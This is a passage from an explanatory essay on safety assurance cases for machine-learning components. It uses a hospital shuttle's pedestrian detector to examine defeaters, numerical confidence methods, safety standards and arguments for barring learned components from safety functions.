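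In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for a good record, such as whether it states the doubt's source and assumptions, who raised it and what should prompt a review. Their card arranges this information under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the shuttle might list the opening of the rehabilitation clinic as a reason to reconsider the doubt about wheelchair users.

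One of their two case studies concerns a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radio signals, radar and cameras. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 per cent of 100 test missions. It also lists one of the safety argument's assumptions, that sensor noise follows the same pattern in every environment. The proposed remedy is to stop the camera from pointing towards the sun. Because the card lists both glare and radar clutter as causes, a reviewer can see that this would help with glare but not with clutter.

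The other case study covers a molecular program, a set of DNA reactions that carries out a computation. Gohar and colleagues have also published 12 more cards from seven systems. They wrote and assessed both case studies themselves and leave user trials to future work. They have therefore shown that the card fits very different systems, but not that reviewers find more mistakes with it. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones.

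### Defeaters proposed by language models

Engineers may overlook defeaters because they lack time or trust their own system, so several groups have asked language models to suggest some. *CoDefeater* (2024) tried this in two case studies. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a larger evaluation, in which three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters. About 52 per cent gave concrete information about what was wrong, where in the argument it was and why it mattered. About 5 per cent were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent.

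Viger's group also asked eight practitioners to use the system while developing assurance cases. They added about 32 per cent of its suggestions to their cases, and found it especially useful as a check after they had made a first attempt. About 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from people and about 30 per cent only from the model.

These last two figures allow a rough estimate of how many defeaters people and the model both missed. If the figures are shares of one combined list, people and the model both found the other 47 per cent. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish in a lake they have not caught. Here the estimate is 23 × 30 / 47, or about 15 more defeaters for every 100 on the list. But the calculation assumes that people and the model search independently. They probably worked from much the same documents and may have missed the same defeaters, in which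 case more than 15 are missing.

Viger argues that suggesting defeaters is a relatively safe use of language models, because a mistaken suggestion creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That holds for each suggestion individually, but a developer could refute a hundred weak ones and present the resolved doubts as proof of a thorough search. The study also did not check whether the defeaters that practitioners found worth recording pointed to real dangers. Some may have been about the wording of the case.

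### How well this answers the objections

Premise 5 is that the argument format hides gaps from the people who write and review the case. Assurance 2.0 answers this well because the writer has to state the distributional assumption as a side-claim, and an open doubt about it changes the status of every claim above it. A reviewer who reads the shuttle's case can find the weakest step in a few minutes. This doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't read the case, as happened with the Nimrod's adviser.

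However, nobody can show that the list of defeaters is complete. In their own example, Bloomfield and Rushby listed two doubts about a statistical method, then added a third entry for "other doubts" because they were not sure they had found them all. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which nobody can declare perfect, and leave methods for the search to a separate document. Indefeasibility therefore depends on the judgement of the people who searched. For example, before anyone thought of wheelchair users, the shuttle's developers could have sincerely said that no credible doubt remained.

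This limitation applies to all safety cases but is worse for neural networks. With ordinary software, a reviewer who has missed a doubt can still rely on tests and analyses whose theories cover cases nobody thought of. But the test of the shuttle's detector omits any kind of pedestrian that is not on the list.

The method doesn't answer premises 2 to 4, and a strict reader would say it confirms them. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the developers could not complete a safety case for the detector alone, which fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view of learned components. A hospital that adopted Assurance 2.0 would currently have to refuse the detector, accept a serious residual doubt, or change the design so that safety no longer depended on the detector.

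There is little evidence on whether cases built this way are better. The strongest is still Hobbs's report on the problems that BlackBerry QNX's earlier cases had missed. Bloomfield and colleagues mention other reports of success with eliminative argumentation, including one by Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. Diemert and Joyce have an interest in the method, since they wrote *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023) with Goodenough and Weinstock, and their company makes a tool for writing assurance cases that now includes the language-model feature.

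The 2020 paper reports "some success" with Assurance 2.0 in training engineers and managers and in research projects with regulators and industry, but gives no figures. In 2024 Clarissa could not yet process refutations, so users could not try the whole method in it. Bloomfield has since listed parts that need more work, including a way for people to demonstrate that they understand the case.

None of these reports compares the method with another on the same system. A trial that did so need not be very large. Researchers could give several teams the shuttle's design and test data without mentioning the wheelchair problem, and ask half the teams to write an ordinary safety case and half to use Assurance 2.0. They could then count how many teams in each group noticed that no wheelchair users had taken part.

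## Confidence arguments and numerical confidence

The shuttle's developers could not determine whether 30,000 crossings by 30 volunteers count as independent, or whether the campus has kinds of pedestrian that the staged tests left out. The hospital still has to decide how much these doubts matter. It could ask the developers for a second argument explaining why the safety case should be believed, or for a number expressing how confident they are in it.

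### A separate argument about confidence

A safety case usually mixes statements about danger with statements about why to believe them. For example, "The shuttle stops within 15 metres" is about danger, while "The technicians calibrated their measuring equipment" is only a reason to trust the 15 metres. Hawkins and colleagues proposed moving statements of the second kind into a separate confidence argument, so that the main argument, about risk, stays short enough to follow. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* explains that the two arguments meet at assurance claim points. In Goal Structuring Notation, the writer marks each point with a shaded rectangle on the line between a claim and its support, and the rectangle refers readers to the relevant part of the confidence argument.

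Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* describes how to write a confidence argument. Developers state the reasoning behind a claim and look for "assurance deficits", which are much the same as defeaters. They fix the deficits they cannot accept. The confidence argument then covers the reasoning, how thoroughly the developers searched for deficits, and why the remaining ones are acceptable.

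For the shuttle, one claim point would be on the line between Claim 1.3 and the record of staged encounters. Its confidence argument might read:

- **Why the tests support the claim.** An observer recorded 3,000 pedestrians on the campus, and the developers staged each kind in the same proportion. Volunteers wore radio tags, so the labels do not depend on anyone's eyesight.
- **How the developers looked for weaknesses.** They asked porters, clinic staff and visitors who uses the route, and hired an outside engineer to look for kinds of pedestrian they had left out.
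- **Why the remaining weaknesses are acceptable.** Kinds that nobody listed make up about 0.2 per cent of encounters, and the detector can afford to miss one in 40 of them. When the developers left known kinds out of the training images, the resulting networks missed one in 100.

The last item also concerns danger, because the shuttle itself might be unsafe if those networks had missed one in ten. Separating the confidence argument from the risk argument therefore works well for the calibration of equipment and badly for the distributional assumption. A manager who read only the risk argument would see a long run of clean tests and a small shaded rectangle. In Assurance 2.0, the same assumption is a side-claim in the main argument, where an unresolved doubt about it leaves the top claim unsupported.

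### Adding up the doubts

The manager may still want to know how much doubt is left altogether. Suppose the top claim follows from twenty supporting claims, all of which must be true, and the assessors doubt each one at 1 per cent. For any two claims A and B,

P(A or B is false) = P(A is false) + P(B is false) − P(both are false)

Leaving out the last term can only overstate the doubt, so the doubt from two claims is at most 2 per cent. The doubt from twenty is at most

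20 × 1% = 20%

This limit holds however the claims are related. If they are independent, the doubt is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%

Bloomfield and Rushby call these the "sum of doubts" and "product" calculations, and suppose that any reasonable estimate lies between them. But the doubt can be much lower if the claims tend to be true or false together, down to 1 per cent if they always are. When either of two lines of argument could be enough, shared assumptions reduce the benefit of having the second. Here the top claim needs all twenty claims, so shared assumptions reduce the doubt, because one shared way of being wrong is less likely than twenty separate ones.

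| Supporting claims, each doubted at 1% | Doubt if the claims are independent | Upper limit on doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 20% |
| 64 | 47% | 64% |
| 256 | 92% | 100% |

Under this calculation, high confidence is hard to justify in a large safety case. To keep the total doubt from 256 claims within 5 per cent, however the claims are related, assessors could have no more than 0.02 per cent doubt in each one, and few people can tell that degree of doubt from 0.2 per cent.

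Adding evidence to a case can lower its calculated confidence, which seems odd. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that splitting an argument into more steps can make each step more convincing. For example, DO-178C requires a layer of detailed requirements between the main requirements and the code for Levels A to C, but not for Level D. The extra layer adds claims, but two small steps are easier to check than one large one. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore let assessors raise the calculated figure. This adjustment is reasonable, but it comes from the assessors' judgement rather than the calculation.

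They also ask why modern aircraft have such a good record when the calculated confidence in them is so low. One reason is that a control system repeats its calculations many times a second, so a rare error often lasts only a cycle or two before the system corrects it. A false claim in the safety case therefore need not lead to an accident. In the same way, 18 per cent doubt about the shuttle would mean an 18 per cent chance that something in its safety case is wrong, not an 18 per cent chance that it will hit somebody.

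The figure of about 0.82 from the twenty claims still matters if the hospital wants to use it as the prior in conservative Bayesian inference, because Bloomfield and Rushby say that useful predictions need a prior above 0.9. They expect people to make the final decision by judging the whole case.

### Bayesian networks, Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

Adding up doubts treats every supporting claim as essential and ignores how the claims are related. Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods that account for these relationships.

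A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each claim or piece of evidence is a node, and arrows show which nodes affect which others. The analyst gives each node a table with its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that feed into it, and software calculates the other probabilities. Littlewood and Wright used such a network to show how good test results could lower confidence.

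The tables are hard to fill in. A claim that depends on ten others, each true or false, needs 1,024 entries, and many of them concern situations that the analyst would rather not think about. Suppose the shuttle's developers are 90 per cent sure that the test images cover the campus, and 99 per cent sure that the detector is safe if they do. They must also say how likely the detector is to be safe if the images do not cover the campus. If they answer 50 per cent, their confidence in the detector is

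0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94

If they later learned that the images leave out wheelchair users, their confidence would fall only to 0.5, because of a figure they might have chosen for lack of a better one.

Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence, either of which a probability of 0.5 can represent. It does this by letting an analyst leave part of their belief uncommitted. Suppose one reviewer commits 0.8 to the claim that the detector is safe and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while another commits 0.6 and leaves 0.4. The usual rule for combining these beliefs multiplies the uncommitted parts, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which leaves a combined belief of 0.92. If the reviewers disagree, the rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest. It assumes that they reached their opinions independently, which is doubtful if both read the same test report.

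Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, adds a base rate to belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The base rate is the probability that the analyst would give the claim without any evidence:

expected probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

In the traffic-cone example from Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, the belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of the 2,440 test cones that the network found, which is not the same as confidence that the network is good enough. The results would make it almost certain that the network fails a requirement to find 99 per cent of cones and almost certain that it passes a requirement to find 90 per cent, yet the belief would be 0.956 in both cases. Even a method that accounts carefully for uncertainty can therefore give a success rate where it should give confidence in a claim.

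### Graydon and Holloway's review for NASA

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, asked whether anyone should rely on calculated confidence when deciding whether to put a critical system into service. They examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used a weighted average. Where they could, they reproduced the example published with each technique and then changed it in a way that should have had an obvious effect. They kept the original weights and rules to avoid the objection that they had misapplied the technique.

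Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. Two of the others had no reproducible worked example, and the third's example was unsuitable for this kind of test.

One technique used Dempster-Shafer theory to combine evidence about hazards. Graydon and Holloway extended its example to 21 hazards, then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable.

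| Version of the argument | Calculated support for "all hazards are under control" |
|---|---|
| Good evidence about every hazard | 0.80 |
| Bad evidence about one hazard | 0.77 |
| The same bad evidence, with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.08 |

Six of the techniques for quantifying confidence allowed good evidence to mask bad or missing evidence, and three were sensitive to how analysts divided up the hazards. In one example, good evidence about the other hazards hid bad evidence about one, although a single uncontrolled hazard can kill people. Describing the same hazards differently then reduced the support to almost nothing, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed.

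Other failures were specific to one technique. In one Bayesian network, Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Another network assessed how often failures happen separately from how serious they are, so it gave the same result whether a system's worst failure was among its rarest or was its most frequent.

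A third technique assessed the list of hazards with a questionnaire, which asked whether there was information about the competence of the staff. Two engineers known to be incompetent could receive the highest score, because evidence of their incompetence would count as such information.

Few of the proposals had been tested on people. In the best test, 31 master's students judged the strength of short arguments. The technique's ratings differed from theirs by about one step on a five-point scale, and the students' own ratings changed by almost as much when they repeated the task. However, the researchers had used the same students' ratings to set up the technique. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate, but the experts had no data on its accuracy.

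Graydon and Holloway think that proponents of a technique have to show by experiment that it works well in most cases. They accept that it might, and do not say that the underlying mathematics is wrong. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with low confidence results have more accidents. Agreement between users would not be enough, because users of a technique that always reported "medium" confidence would agree perfectly.

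### Replies to the review

*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) traces many of the implausible results to the way Bayesian networks handle false premises. The paper's own network counts a conclusion as supported only when all its premises are true and the reasoning is sound. This gives a lower limit on belief, and analysts no longer have to guess how likely a system is to be safe when part of its argument has failed.

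Nešić and colleagues tried this on four of the review's counterexamples. The first, an argument about two hazards, gave a belief of 0.81, and undermining the evidence about one hazard reduced it to 0.08. With 20 hazards, belief fell from 0.56 to 0.057 when evidence about one of them was missing, and to 0.063 when the analysts distrusted the list of hazards. These responses are far more sensible. But the team chose the examples themselves, and set several inputs by hand to produce a starting figure close to the one in the review.

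Their method also only partly solves the problem with hazards. When they added 18 hazards with equally good evidence, belief fell from 0.81 to 0.56. They consider this realistic, since more hazards mean more ways for the system to be unsafe. But an analyst could also turn one hazard into many by describing it in more detail. For example, the shuttle's developers could split "misses a pedestrian" into 19 hazards, one for each kind of pedestrian. The calculated belief would then fall unless they raised their confidence about each kind, even though the shuttle would be just as safe.

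Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques in the review failed because each tried to judge an argument's soundness and the confidence it deserves at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether an argument is logically sound, and assign probabilities only if it is. An argument with bad evidence about one hazard would fail the first step, so it would not receive a reassuring confidence value of 0.77.

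This rule handles masked evidence well. It helps less with the incompetent engineers, because a reviewer still has to notice their incompetence. The numbers also still depend on how finely the writers divide their claims. When they wrote their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried the review's examples on their own method. They also said the review had found implausible results for all twelve techniques, but it had found them for nine.

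Under the rule, the shuttle case has no number to calculate yet, because two doubts about Claim 1.3 are unresolved and so the case is not sound. The tool Clarissa does let assessors choose a confidence for a claim still in doubt, which can help developers see how far the doubt spreads. A strict assessor would enter zero, and the top claim would get zero too. Bloomfield and Rushby see numerical confidence as most useful for less critical systems, where developers want to know how much assurance they can leave out, and for comparing the doubts that remain in a finished case.

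### What practitioners do

Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and reported the results in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*. The participants worked in the automotive, aviation, defence, rail and other industries, and averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. All had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists drawn from standards or company guidance.

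Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Another 13 knew of such methods but had not used them in practice. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of them and one had a positive opinion. Several thought that a number with no basis was worse than no number, because managers who trust numbers in the rest of engineering would trust this one too. Others did not know how to interpret the results. One asked how a company would defend 86 per cent confidence to a regulator.

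The amount of work was another obstacle. One recent method based on Dempster-Shafer theory needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A case with 300 such items and 200 claims above them would need 1,800 numbers, and somebody would have to justify each one.

The participant with a positive opinion liked to give experts an arbitrary starting figure and ask them to correct it. This probably makes answering easier, but people's estimates tend to stay close to the first figure they see, so a different starting figure might produce a different answer.

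The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and Diemert has an interest in methods that use defeaters, so these proportions may not hold for the whole industry. The interviews also don't show whether the methods people trust work. For example, reviewers approved all six of BlackBerry QNX's earlier cases without finding the problems its engineers later uncovered.

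### A trial on a frontier AI system

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al., 2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to examine an argument that an advanced AI model lacks the ability to help people carry out harmful cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on their confidence in the argument, but trying to do so helped them improve it.

To estimate confidence in the claims at the bottom of the argument, they used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Language models took the place of the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and leaves a written record of the reasons for each estimate. But models trained on similar text may share errors, and their agreement would then be no evidence that the estimate is right. To check the estimates' accuracy,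 researchers would have to compare many of them with what later turned out to be true.

### Why machine learning makes the problem worse

An assessor is calibrated if about nine in ten of the claims they hold with 90 per cent confidence turn out to be true. The hospital can get reasonably well-founded figures for some parts of the shuttle's safety case. Manufacturers have records of brake failures, and the zero-failure bound gives the statistical doubt that remains after a test with no failures. Nešić and colleagues suggest using published experiments on how well code reviews and software tests find faults.

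No comparable record exists for the claim that the staged pedestrians represent the people on the campus. It is also likely to be the weakest claim in the case. Suppose the assessors doubt the other 19 supporting claims at 1 per cent each, and treat all twenty as independent:

| Doubt that the test data match the campus | Doubt in the top claim |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 59% |

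Experts can disagree widely about how likely a system is to fail. Graydon describes an exercise in which twelve experts estimated the failure rate of the same system, then revised their estimates after hearing from the others. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The average estimates of the other nine still differed by a factor of a hundred or more.

The adjustment for doubts about the cone detector's data set has the same weakness. If it moved half of the opinion to uncertainty, the belief would fall from 0.956 to 0.48, and nobody could tell from the 2,440 cones whether half was the right amount.

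Developers could begin to build the missing record by writing down, before each new detector enters service, how confident they are that its miss rate on the campus will be no worse than on the test track. They could then check the claim against the miss rate measured in service. To find out whether nine in ten claims made at 90 per cent confidence are true, they would need dozens of detectors, each with tens of thousands of correctly labelled encounters on its own route. A company that runs shuttles at many hospitals might manage this in a few years, but by then it would probably be using a different kind of network.

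## The case for barring learned components from safety functions

A hospital that cannot say how far it trusts the detector might prefer a rule that makes the question unnecessary by barring learned components from safety functions, whatever argument their developers offer. If a good safety case were enough, the shuttle's developers could still win approval by resolving the doubts about their test data, but under this rule their case would not be considered.

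### Who holds the strict position

The best-known statement close to this position comes from David Parnas, a pioneer of software engineering. His 2017 column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, in Communications of the ACM, called devices that use heuristics to create an illusion of intelligence "a risk we should not accept". He uses "heuristic" to mean a rule of thumb based on experience rather than theory, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. He counts machine learning as heuristic because trained programs may fail in unusual situations. He argues that people can use rules of thumb safely because most of them will ignore a rule that tells them to do something stupid, whereas a computer will follow it.

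Parnas allows heuristics in two cases, to choose among answers that are all acceptable and to speed up a search that would reach the same result without them. Parnas (2018), in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, condensed this into a rule that engineers should use heuristics only where the result will be correct even if the heuristic chooses badly. Under this rule, the shuttle's network could decide which part of an image a verified program examines first, but not whether anyone is there.

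His rule is broader than the strict one because it also excludes hand-written rules of thumb, but it is less absolute. He advises readers to "be hesitant about using AI" where the response matters, and he accepts that something labelled AI is sometimes a sound algorithm.

Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun reached a similar position by experiment. They took laser scans from Apollo, a driverless car platform, and found that adding one or two random points outside the driving area to a scan of more than 100,000 points could make the neural network miss an obstacle on the road. In a 2019 letter, Zhou and Sun called the result "a case against mission critical applications" of machine learning. Lewis and Denning, whose article had prompted the letter, replied that they agreed completely. The experiment is good evidence against that network as it stood in 2019, but extending the conclusion to every learned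 component takes a further argument.

Heidy Khlaaf made the case more recently in Christiane Weihe's April 2025 interview *AI algorithms are unsuitable for safety-critical applications*. Khlaaf is a safety engineer who has worked on audits of nuclear plants and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She argues that AI systems have persistent problems with accuracy because they produce their results by statistical inference. This reason is too broad because it would also exclude conventional radar, which uses statistics to decide whether an echo is an aircraft. Engineers accept radar because they know how often it errs.

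In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West instead want AI in defence and other critical systems to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to older technology. A learned component that met them would be allowed. Khlaaf's institute has called for an outright ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, but that ban covers generative AI in reactor licensing, not learned components in the reactors.

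Many designers roughly follow the strict rule without stating it as a principle. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), safety-critical designs traditionally keep unverifiable machine learning outputs out of the layer that guarantees safety, so that a network's errors cannot reach that layer.

### What the safety standards rule out

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the software part of the general standard IEC 61508 in its 2010 edition. AI is "not recommended" above SIL 1, and the standard is neutral at SIL 1, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI.

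The entry is narrower than this summary suggests. It appears in a table of techniques for designing software architecture, titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and concerns programs that help a running system to diagnose and correct faults, not programs that recognise pedestrians. It is also weaker than a ban, because the standard's definition lets developers use a "not recommended" technique if they give their reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor.

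The European railway software standard has a similar entry with a wider title. The older version, EN 50128, listed "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction" as not recommended from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its successor, EN 50716, has a row for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which covers neural networks. The entry makes no recommendation for or against at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1.

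A working group is preparing an amendment. In the draft *Railway Applications*, it plans to explain that the table is primarily for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, and to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. These changes would make AI easier to use in those tools and areas, but not in a train's safety functions.

The group that maintains IEC 61508 has dealt with learned components in separate documents. One is the technical report TR 5469, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), published in January 2024. According to the summary in Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), it covers AI inside a safety function, which the strict rule forbids, as well as conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

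TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to Class I. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but developers can identify other methods that give the system the properties it needs. No adequate set of methods is known for Class III. Class III comes closest to a bar, but a technology can leave it when someone finds adequate methods. TR 5469 cannot forbid anything, because a technical report only gives information. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

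### Rules that admit learned components under conditions

The new EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers of certain safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" to use a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) interpret "self-evolving behaviour" as covering only systems that continue to learn in use.

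Suppose a circular saw stops when a camera and a neural network detect a person too close to the blade. If the network no longer learns after training, the saw falls outside that clause. It may still need independent assessment as a device that detects people, unless its manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, which the EU accepts as showing compliance. Whether anyone outside the company checks the network may therefore depend on whether a committee has finished such a standard.

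The EU's AI Act builds on this. A safety component that needs independent assessment counts as high-risk, and its provider has duties that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a law in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes the opposite approach from the strict rule. Wolny and colleagues describe the safety case as the specification's key deliverable, so a carmaker may use a learned component if it argues convincingly that the remaining risk is reasonable. They add that following such guidance can hardly guarantee a strong argument.

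EASA, the European aviation regulator, falls between these positions because its bar covers only some safety functions and could be lifted. In its concept papers on machine learning, it expects that, for now, it will not accept learned components in software at the two most critical levels, A and B. It plans to revise this limit as experience grows, and in late 2025 it began consulting on more detailed rules.

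Some conditions for admitting learned components might exclude as many of them as a ban would. IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, guidance from a British engineering institution, calls for data with integrity equal to that of the safety function. If "equal integrity" means that labels may be wrong no more often than the function may fail, the shuttle's labellers could make only one mistake in 10,000 labels. At the strict end of SIL 4, they could make only one in 100,000.

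### The argument for a bar

The case for the strict rule has four premises:

- With present methods, nobody can justify giving a safety function to a learned component.
- A component that nobody can justify is unacceptable.
- A simpler alternative exists if engineers are willing to change the problem.
- Regulators who decide case by case will drift towards approval.

A regulator who accepts only the first two premises can reject every inadequate safety case. The strict rule changes the outcome only when a safety case looks adequate, so the argument for it depends mostly on the claim that regulators will drift towards approval and often mistake bad safety cases for good ones.

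#### Whether anyone can justify a learned component

Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, agrees that engineers generally cannot trace a neural network's values back to requirements, but expects them to be able to adapt their methods fairly quickly. He directs research programmes at CEA List, a French public institute that builds verification tools.

He points out that experts once dismissed formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis wrote that "program verification is bound to fail". Certification processes in aviation, rail and nuclear power now recommend these methods. Perlis also called AI researchers "illusionists", a remark that Parnas quotes.

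Some learned components do have a specification. For ACAS-XU, an aircraft anti-collision system that Terrier gives as an example, engineers can state mathematically what a network should do and try to prove that it does. The proof is possible in theory, but the number of combinations to check grows very quickly. Terrier also reports that his institute verified a learning-based system for anchor line ruptures on offshore platforms, including its behaviour under realistic disturbances to its input. If this account of its own work is right, the institute has already produced the kind of evidence that supporters of a bar consider impossible, at least for a narrow task.

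The strict rule also covers components that nobody worries about. If the shuttle's technicians measured stopping distances with sandbags and fitted a curve to the results, the braking program's distance formula would come from data too. A rule that excluded the detector but allowed the curve would have to be based on size, complexity or the lack of a specification, rather than on learning.

The premise still holds for the detector itself. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American research agenda, warns that existing risk management techniques may be insufficient when machine learning is part of a safety system. That is a reason to refuse the detector now, but not to refuse every future detector without looking at the evidence.

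#### Whether an unjustified component is unacceptable

Parnas writes that "we cannot trust a device unless we know how it works". But the hospital already trusts bus drivers, and nobody knows in detail how a driver recognises a pedestrian. Parnas would reply that drivers notice when a rule of thumb leads to something absurd. This is a good reason to expect fewer absurd mistakes from drivers, but it concerns how they perform, which the hospital could check by observing them, and does not explain how they recognise pedestrians.

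The premise also rests on the assumption that the quality of the engineering argument determines whether a system is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, thought acceptability also depended on public values. Khlaaf and Myers West recount his view that in a democracy, technologists estimate the risk and public institutions decide how much of it to accept. On this view, neither the shuttle's developers nor a safety engineer may decide for everyone whether the detector is acceptable.

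The premise is most plausible when nobody can estimate the risk and the alternative is known to be tolerable. For example, a hospital that already has a safe bus service has little reason to risk using a detector with an unknown miss rate.

#### Whether a simpler alternative exists

Parnas describes an assembly line where workers tossed their tools into a box and human assistants found them when needed. A research laboratory tried to replace the assistants with robots, but no vision program could find the right tool in the heap. Eventually the workers handed each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its position. Parnas concludes that it is wiser to change the problem than to accept a heuristic solution.

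The hospital could do the same by running its shuttle at 6 km/h instead of 20. If the shuttle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers, it needs nearly 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. If it stopped for every object that close, it would stop for hedges, bins and people on the pavement, so it has to recognise who is in danger. From 6 km/h it needs only 70 centimetres to brake, so a laser scanner could stop it for anything within two metres ahead without identifying the object. Driverless carts in factories have long worked similarly. But a 3-kilometre trip would take 30 minutes instead of nine.

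This solution does not extend to ordinary roads. A car at 100 km/h that braked hard for every plastic bag would cause crashes behind it, and nobody has written a specification of a pedestrian that a conventional program could follow. Parnas's general remarks about alternatives are also out of date. He wrote that conventional programs are usually more efficient than neural networks, and he cited the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to block bots as evidence that machines could not read reliably. Programs have since learned to solve such puzzles, largely with neural networks.

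Supporters of the ban can still argue that if only a learned component can do a task, no machine should do it. For driving, that leaves the task to humans, so the harm the ban prevents has to be compared with the harm human drivers cause.

#### Whether case-by-case decisions drift towards approval

Khlaaf and Myers West give some evidence that standards loosen when developers write them. A safety case should show that a system meets a target set beforehand by studying the risks. Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models instead refers to a "robustness target set based on a safety case". If the safety case also sets the target, developers can choose whatever level the system already reaches.

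A more technical weakness has the same effect. Wolny and colleagues report a problem that other researchers found in AMLAS, a popular pattern for machine learning safety cases. AMLAS breaks a claim of sufficient safety down into claims that the training data is good enough and that the model is correct enough. How good the data must be and how correct the model must be depend on each other, so neither claim has a fixed pass mark. A reviewer could therefore lower the standard slightly with each review without breaking a rule.

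Whether a bar would do better depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose developers submit 100 detectors, of which 20 are safe enough, and that reviewers always approve nine in ten of the safe ones:

| Unsafe detectors that reviewers approve | Safe detectors in service | Unsafe detectors in service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 18 | 20 |
| 1 in 20 | 18 | 4 |
| None, because of a bar | 0 | 0 |

The lenient reviewers approve more unsafe detectors than safe ones, so a ban looks sensible. With the strict reviewers, a ban is better only if an unsafe detector does more than four and a half times as much harm as a safe one does good. Nobody has measured these rates for neural networks.

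A bar can also weaken over time. Wolny and colleagues note that some manufacturers have already put AI into machines as assistance functions, and that these could eventually become safety functions. Under a strict bar, the maker of the circular saw could call its person detector an assistance function and write no safety case, but workers would still come to rely on it. Parnas himself warns that programs that almost always work are dangerous because people learn to depend on them.

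### The comparison with human drivers

The strongest objection to banning learned components is that, if driving can't be automated without them, a ban would prolong human driving and the deaths it causes. Railway engineers have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Waymo's cars appear to meet this standard for injuries, but they have not yet been shown to meet it for deaths.

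Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving, which now causes about 4,000 of the country's 40,000 road deaths a year. If they halved the death rate, they would save 2,000 lives a year, and if they doubled it, they would cost 4,000 more. A regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths, and thought these the only possible outcomes, would permit the cars if the better outcome had a probability p such that

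2,000 × p > 4,000 × (1 − p), so p > 2/3

No aviation regulator would certify an airliner on a two-in-three chance that it was safe. The comparative argument requires so little confidence because the existing system already causes deaths, whereas keeping an airliner on the ground causes none.

Releasing the cars gradually makes the argument stronger. Over 1 per cent of driving, human drivers would cause about 33 deaths a month. Cars twice as safe would cause about 17, and cars twice as dangerous about 67, so the regulator would learn within a month or two which kind it had allowed. The more dangerous cars would cause about 33 extra deaths a month until the regulator stopped the release.

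A ban prevents regulators from learning this way, unless another country permits the cars and publishes its figures. Supporters of a ban therefore have to say how many deaths they would accept to avoid relying on a component that nobody understands.

### Why a lower average is not enough

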